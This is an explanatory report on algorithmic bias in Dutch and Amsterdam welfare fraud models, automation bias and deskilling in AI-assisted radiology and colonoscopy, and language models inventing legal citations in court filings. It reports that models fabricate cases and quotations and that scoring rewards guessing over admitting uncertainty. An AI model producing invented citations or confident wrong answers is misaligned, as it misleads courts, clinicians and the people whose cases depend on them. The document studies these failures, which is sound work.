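Enforcement records show where inspectors looked as well as where people broke the rules. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 5% of each group's applications contain an error. Inspectors check 1,000 from one group and find 50 errors, but check only 200 from the other and find 10. If an agency trains a model on all the files and counts unchecked ones as correct, the error rates appear to be 0.5% and 0.1%, so the more heavily inspected group looks five times as risky. The model then sends more of that group's files for inspection, inspectors find more errors there, and the next round of training data exaggerates the difference further.

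Training only on checked files would solve the problem in this example, since both groups would show an error rate of 5%. It would not be enough if inspectors demanded more documents from one group or judged its mistakes more harshly. Checking a random sample of applications by the same standard would be sounder. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a similar problem in policing, where algorithms trained on recorded crime also learn which groups the police watched most closely.

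The Dutch model was open to this kind of feedback because staff kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications. A family that lost its benefit over a missing signature could, in principle, become an example of an incorrect application and raise the scores of similar families. But there is little evidence that such feedback strengthened the nationality indicator. When staff retrained the model in 2018, nationality no longer helped to predict errors, and by October they had removed it. A strong feedback loop would probably have made nationality seem more predictive.

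### The model and the recovery rules

The financial ruin that made the scandal famous came mainly from how the tax authority treated families after they were selected. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature or an incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefit a family had received.

Suppose a low-income parent's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €14,400, and she owes the remaining €600 but pays only €500. A proportionate rule would base the benefit on the €14,900 that the childcare centre received. She would be entitled to €14,304 and would have to return €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have to return all €14,400, or 150 times as much.

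If officials labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, the office also presumed that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and no longer let them pay in instalments. Poorer families crossed this threshold more easily because they received more benefit. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

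A parliamentary committee examined these policies in 2020 and called the result an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. According to Amnesty International, the committee criticized harsh recovery of benefits, unexplained decisions and years in which parents had no real chance to prove their innocence. All of these could have occurred without a risk model.

The number of people the model selected also suggests that it explains only part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent about 7,200 to reviewers from the start of 2013 to the end of 2018, or more if many others scored above 0.8. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents, often because they suspected a childcare organisation of fraud. The score influenced which parents faced the recovery rules, which determined how much a small mistake cost them. With proportionate rules, a biased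 score would still have caused unfair delays and paperwork for some families but would rarely have bankrupted them.

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 people who had registered as possible victims, though not all of them qualified, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Recognised parents had received an average of about €40,400, and the government had paid over €1.7 billion in total, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. Dividing the total by the average gives an unofficial estimate of roughly 42,000 recognised parents, based on rounded figures.

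The number of recognised victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Its claim concerned parents whose benefit the tax authority had stopped on the grounds that they had not replied to its letters. The finance ministry rejected the claim in July in a letter to parliament, the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). It said its mailing records showed only that a standard letter had gone out, not whether or how the parent had responded. It refused to reopen the assessments.

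None of these totals measures the harm done by the algorithm. One ground for recognition is that officials treated a parent with prejudice, for example by ending the benefit without an individual assessment or rejecting a claim over the slightest irregularity. A parent could meet that test without ever receiving a high risk score.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Public agencies in other countries, including Denmark and France, have continued to use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. Amsterdam tried to show that a city could do this fairly, as Guo and Geiger (2025) describe in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, part of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

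The city's model, Smart Check, assessed whether welfare applications needed further investigation. Officials spent a great deal of time and money following the recommended practices. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide in its *Researchworthiness* entry for the model. Tests on past data revealed bias, so the city revised the model and tried it on real applications. According to the investigation's summary, published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women. The city abandoned the project, and the register gives September 2023 as the end date.

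The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post and so a weaker source, adds that the model used 15 inputs and excluded sensitive characteristics. It reports that the early version wrongly singled out migrants and men. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training cases, but in the pilot the bias shifted to Dutch nationals and women. Such a correction balances errors in one set of past cases, but new applicants may differ from past ones, and an adjustment that helps one group can move errors onto another.

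Any correction also faces a mathematical limit, because two common standards of fairness conflict, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). One requires that flagged people be equally likely to have the predicted outcome in every group, and the other requires equal error rates across groups. If the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, a model cannot meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction.

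Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 200 applications in group A and 100 in group B contain errors. In each group, a model finds 60% of the errors, and half of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 240 people in group A, 120 of them wrongly, and 120 people in group B, 60 of them wrongly. Of the applicants who made no error, the model flags 15% in group A (120 of 800) but 6.7% in group B (60 of 900). Equalising those rates would make flags more reliable for one group than for the other.

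The conflict does not justify every disparity. In the US case, a better target removed most of the measured bias, and the Dutch model lost no useful information when nationality was removed. Amsterdam's experience is harder to interpret because it involved one city and one model, but it shows that careful preparation and a correction that works on past data can still fail with new applicants. The pilot served its purpose, since the city found the problem and stopped before using Smart Check routinely in its decisions.

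### Are human decisions any fairer?

Abandoning a biased model does not make decisions fair, because the people who then make them can also be biased. Dutch officials discriminated even without the risk model. Amnesty International describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In the US case, unequal treatment by people and institutions had already shaped the cost data that the algorithm used.

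An organisation also cannot assume that human reviewers will correct a biased score. In the US hospital, doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and saw additional information about each patient, but on average they left the racial disparity almost unchanged. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

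A single score removes the variation between human decision-makers, so an applicant it disadvantages cannot reapply and hope for a fairer official. Human decisions also vary less when officials share a prejudice or follow a common instruction, as the search for Ghanaian applicants shows. But even a shared prejudice usually stays within one organisation, while a vendor can sell the same score to hundreds of organisations.

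The same uniformity makes a score easier to audit and repair. An auditor can run thousands of past cases through a model, change one input and see which results change. Obermeyer and colleagues could even train new versions to predict something else, but nobody can ask a thousand doctors to redo three years of decisions with a different goal. A corrected model can also reach every user in one update, while retraining staff is slow and may not work.

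Checking how a risk model works depends on access and good records. In July 2017 the Dutch tax authority told the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that the tax authority's earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete. Investigators then obtained eight scorecards, which showed that the model had used nationality from at least March 2016. The office had not documented the model's earlier training, so the investigators could not check for themselves what the model had done in its first three years.

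## Doctors reading medical images with AI

Medicine offers some of the best measurements of overreliance, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether the doctor was right. Doctors at the US hospital with the biased care-management algorithm left its racial disparity almost unchanged, but it's unclear from enrolment records whether they trusted the score too much or had other reasons. Researchers can test for overreliance more directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

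When an AI gives doctors wrong advice in experiments, they often follow it. But in a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found more breast cancers than those working without it, and did much less reading.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

Radiologists grade mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a scale called BI-RADS that helps doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

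| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested a wrong grade, they resisted it better than their juniors but still gave the wrong grade more often than the right one. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to accept a grade that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

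The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every image and the experiment did not measure their accuracy without one. If the inexperienced group would have scored 60% unaided, for example, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. In another simulation, with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

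Experience may protect doctors more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on the most experienced readers.

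These were errors of commission. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested for errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

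Eye tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44, compared with 0.47 without AI). This drop was small compared with the large fall in detection, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead the same readers, who correctly cleared 39% of 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, compared with 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, shows how this could happen in a healthy case where six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when working alone. The AI put three marks on the images, but with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, and only two readers then raised a false alarm. The low scores may have reassured the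 readers.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give doctors a possible diagnosis in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan on six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult a version with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

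The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used the model, although they didn't have to.

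The trial shows that a 20-hour course did not fully protect these doctors from bad AI advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial cannot show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group. The trial also had no group working without AI, so although it compares good AI advice with bad, it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without any.

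Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. Sánchez describes an earlier randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not measure why the doctors gained so little. A later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

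Some of this behaviour has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise a machine may become worse at taking over from it. She wrote about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to human operators, including the hard part of the job, noticing that something had gone wrong and taking control.

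But the routine work had also kept operators in practice. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it, and has less recent experience to help predict what the plant will do next. The first operators of an automated plant can still use skills they learned before automation, but later operators may never learn them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

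Her argument predicts that doctors who work with automated help for a period will become less skilled at working without it, an effect called deskilling. A good place to look for it is colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious tissue on the screen.

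### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial, in which the AI was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

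Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Relative to the starting rate it was about 21%:

6.0 ÷ 28.4 = 0.21

The doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. On average, they found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure.

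The study cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics carried out 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a significant fall. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for the procedure, or how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

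Detection rates fell most at two clinics where they had started high. This could be regression to the mean, in which more ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones even if nobody's skill has changed.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, below the original unaided rate of 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. If lost skill were the only change, the AI would probably make up for at least some of it, and perhaps all. The rate could also be lower than before, even with AI, because the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

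Across 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection rates by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this figure may overstate the benefit of AI. If doctors in those trials had grown used to AI and then worked less carefully without it, their unaided detection rates would have been artificially low.

The closest replication did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a less well-validated measure than the adenoma detection rate.

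| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate, 0.69, is outside that range. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things, but it is some evidence against a large, lasting loss.

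The studies may not conflict, because the doctors in Poland switched between days with and without AI, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have formed a habit of waiting for the marks on the screen but kept the skill to work without them.

Other evidence is also mixed. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which doctors became no worse at detection without AI after it was introduced, though they may have improved over time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

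In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a fall in one unaided skill need not be harmful, because doctors may redirect their attention to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. The loss becomes dangerous if the AI fails or is unavailable and nobody has kept up the old skill. The Polish researchers replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for better trials.

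### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

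Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, an increase of 29%. Their reading workload was 44% lower. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results, which cover the cancers that screening had missed.

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers set out to test whether AI increased the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the confidence interval, from 35% fewer to 18% more, ruled that out. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did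 not lead to more false alarms.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was higher with AI:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

This improvement came mostly from radiologists with AI finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

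MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together, so its results include the effects of any automation bias. If the radiologists overlooked some cancers because the AI had not marked them, those losses were too small to outweigh the gains. The published results do not show how many cancers the AI missed but the radiologists caught.

### Better on average, worse at catching errors

AI can improve radiologists' overall results while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer, and the AI marks the cancer in 900 of them and misses it in 100. The table gives invented numbers for how many cancers a radiologist finds.

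| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer (900 women) | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| AI misses the cancer (100 women) | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Total found | 780 | 840 |

With AI, the radiologist finds 60 more cancers in total but catches only 30% of the cancers the AI misses, down from 60% without AI. Researchers would be right to report a clear success in a trial that counts all cancers and a serious failure in an experiment restricted to those the AI misses.

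The balance depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. In this example the radiologist gains 10 percentage points on the cancers it marks and loses 30 on those it misses, so the gains and losses are equal at a miss rate of:

10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

Suppose a clinic buys a new scanner whose images differ from the AI's training data, and the AI's miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. The radiologist would now find 720 cancers with the AI and 740 without it. Turning the AI off would raise the number to 740 only if the radiologist's unaided skill had not declined.

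A clinic might not notice that it had passed this point. Sánchez recounts how hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had detected only 33% of sepsis cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of working out how often it failed.

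### From planted errors to real clinics

Laboratory tests with planted errors are useful for showing that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice, and for comparing groups of doctors or software designs under equal conditions, but they don't reliably predict how many errors will get through in a clinic. In the British eye-tracking study, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, and the AI had missed over a third of them, whereas in MASAI's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or diagnosed later.

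It is unclear whether test conditions make automation bias look worse or milder than it is. Volunteers may take less care than they would with a real patient, which would exaggerate the bias. But they also see many errors in a short time, which may make them more wary than a radiologist whose AI has been right for months. The low-prevalence effect also makes rare cancers easier to miss in practice.

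Screening programmes could use their ordinary work to measure radiologists' catch rate, which is the share of cancers missed by the AI that radiologists found anyway. For each cancer that radiologists found at screening, and each interval cancer diagnosed later, the programme can check whether the AI had marked it on the screening mammogram. The figure would be somewhat too high if some cancers that both missed were never diagnosed, but it would come from real patients and real AI errors.

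### Changes to the software

The best trial evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the research group behind the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan. The group gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, a confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

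The method may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, and other language models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all three models make the same mistake, the light turns green and gives the doctor more reason to accept the wrong answer.

Showing doctors why the AI reached its answer has had mixed results. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* tested six radiologists on 200 mammograms, some with deliberately misleading AI output. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the misleading cases without an explanation, and in about 17% when the software highlighted the parts of the image behind its result. But according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

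Developers can also change the threshold at which a system marks something as suspicious. Taib and colleagues recommend considering the effects of missed cancers when setting it, because their readers coped much better with false alarms than with misses. However, a lower threshold produces more marks, which take time to check. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

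None of these changes preserves doctors' skill at working without AI. To maintain that skill, van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with the system switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Sánchez suggests also tracking how often doctors overrule the AI, but warns that the number is hard to interpret. Doctors who almost never overrule the AI may have stopped checking its results, or they may have an accurate system and easy cases.

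## Invented citations in court filings

Courts in the United States and many other countries follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions to support their arguments. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents citing decisions that a language model made up. A doctor who misses a cancer while working with AI may not find out for years, but anyone with a legal database can look up a case before citing it. Even so, lawyers, their opponents and judges have missed invented cases.

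In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, as Hicks describes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Eight days earlier, another court had ruled on fake citations from someone without a lawyer, according to eDiscovery Today (2025).

### Why language models invent cases

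American case citations have a fixed format. "*Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338" names the parties and refers to page 1338 of volume 15 in a series of published decisions. A model trained on many citations can produce a new one with believable names and numbers, whether or not the case exists. "*Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338" looks equally convincing, but researchers created it for a test by putting the wrong names on a real reference.

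Common ways of training and scoring models also reward guessing, according to research that Demir summarises in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). If a model has a 20% chance of guessing each of 100 answers correctly, and wrong answers lose no points, it will score about 20 points by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. In a court filing, however, a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

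Search-based legal tools search a database for relevant decisions, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The search may miss the right decision, or the model may misstate a real one. In one evaluation that Demir cites, commercial tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. A separate study found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models.

Demir tested how language models answer when the correct ruling is not among the choices. Each of the 5,314 questions asked which of several rulings came from a cited case. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six models chose a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of these questions. They ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

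### Growth of the known cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting court decisions about hallucinated material in April 2025. His database now covers dozens of countries.

| Date of count | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Of the 2,203 cases in the October count, 1,264 were from 2026. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases the same month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

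Most cases involve self-represented people, who often cannot afford a lawyer or a legal database. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in mid-October. Self-represented people accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Small firms may have nobody to check a colleague's work, but they also make up much of the profession, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. Only 34 of the cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, but tools from the two main databases that lawyers use to check citations also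 appeared, Westlaw's in six and Lexis's in three.

The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the counts for recent quarters are probably incomplete. The database held about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it listed 939 from before 2026 (2,203 − 1,264), so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of these later. Similar late additions could erase the fall between the second and third quarters. The fourth quarter is on pace for about 200 cases, which is stronger evidence of a real decline, though the newest figures are also the least complete.

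### What the database leaves out

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin states that it does not track all fake citations, so it omits those that nobody noticed and those that a court ignored or mentioned only in passing. It can also include mistakes that had nothing to do with AI. In one listed case, a Missouri court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a human had made the errors.

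The count also can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written material. Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI writing in civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026 and found them in more than a third of the suits, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. If AI use is anywhere near that common elsewhere, the known cases are a very small share of AI-assisted filings. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". But neither the count nor the Stanford figure shows what share of invented citations courts catch.

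*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. A similar study of the courts could better estimate how common invented citations are by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings, including those that nobody had challenged.

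### How one filing passed every check

The person who drafts a document, a supervising lawyer, the opponent and the judge should each have a chance to catch an invented citation. None of them stopped the false citations in *Payne v. State*, a murder case in Georgia.

Hannah Payne, who is serving life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft briefs opposing the request and a proposed order for the judge to sign. Trial judges often ask lawyers to draft orders to save time. Leslie later acknowledged that she had not independently checked the AI's citations, according to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Payne v. State*.

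The district attorney's office allowed the briefs to be filed and changed its AI policies only afterwards. Payne's lawyers had a chance to check the citations, but the false ones stayed in. The trial judge then adopted much of the proposed order, Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports. The proposed order had 37 pages and the final order 33, according to Law&Crime, so someone edited the text without removing the false citations.

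The Georgia Supreme Court found them on appeal. At a hearing in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked Leslie about the citations after both sides had finished their arguments, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026). She said that her draft had been revised and that she did not believe the citations came from the prosecution. Peterson pointed out that her earlier brief also contained nonexistent material.

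The justices found nine citations in the trial judge's order that were invented or did not support the point they were cited for. Leslie then identified 12 more errors, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*. In May the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, set aside the trial judge's order and sent the case back, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

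Automation bias may explain why Leslie accepted the citations, but it is a poor explanation for why the judge did, since the judge probably did not know that AI had written them. Judges expect prosecutors to have read the cases they cite, so once Leslie had signed the brief, a reader had no particular reason to suspect that a chatbot had guessed its citations.

Opponents gain from exposing such errors, but they cannot always catch them. In a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, the judge noted that the opposing party had no lawyer and so could not be expected to spot the phony citations. In June 2026 another judge removed lawyers from both sides of a case after learning that both had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). Courts have begun to admonish lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations, and in at least two cases judges refused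 them legal fees or other relief, according to an ABA Journal article that Currier (2026) quotes.

### Invented material in other judges' orders

False material has entered judges' own orders in cases besides Payne's. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside Judge Henry Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public education and gave the case to another judge. Wingate's orders had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). In November 2025 Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order after finding two false quotations from earlier cases, according to Charlotin's database.

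Higher courts corrected all three orders, but many trial court orders never reach a higher court, so false citations in them are less likely to be discovered.

### Can software find the errors?

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) of Princeton University tested whether AI could check legal citations. They built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts in which models had to find the errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 were short AI-written summaries of real rulings, most of them wrong. The researchers reported results on 390 excerpts set aside for testing.

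They scored each model with three measures:

recall = errors found ÷ all errors

precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the software's catch rate, while precision is the share of its alerts that are right. F1 combines them into one score, which is high only if both are high. With search tools and up to 30 steps for each excerpt, GPT-5 achieved 84.4% recall and 40.8% precision:

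F1 = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55, or 55%

For every 100 errors, a court clerk using this system would receive about 207 alerts, of which about 84 would be correct and 123 would be false alarms. The system would miss the other 16 errors.

A much larger share of the alerts would probably be false on ordinary filings. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error. At that rate, GPT-5's precision implies roughly four false alarms for every ten correct citations. A brief with 100 citations, two of them wrong, would then produce about 41 alerts, of which at most two would be correct. This estimate is rough because the software also flagged quotations and statements of law, but a clerk who received that many false alarms might start to ignore the alerts.

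GPT-5's recall depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The case name and reference do not match | 100% |
| The quotation is not accurate | 95.2% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% |

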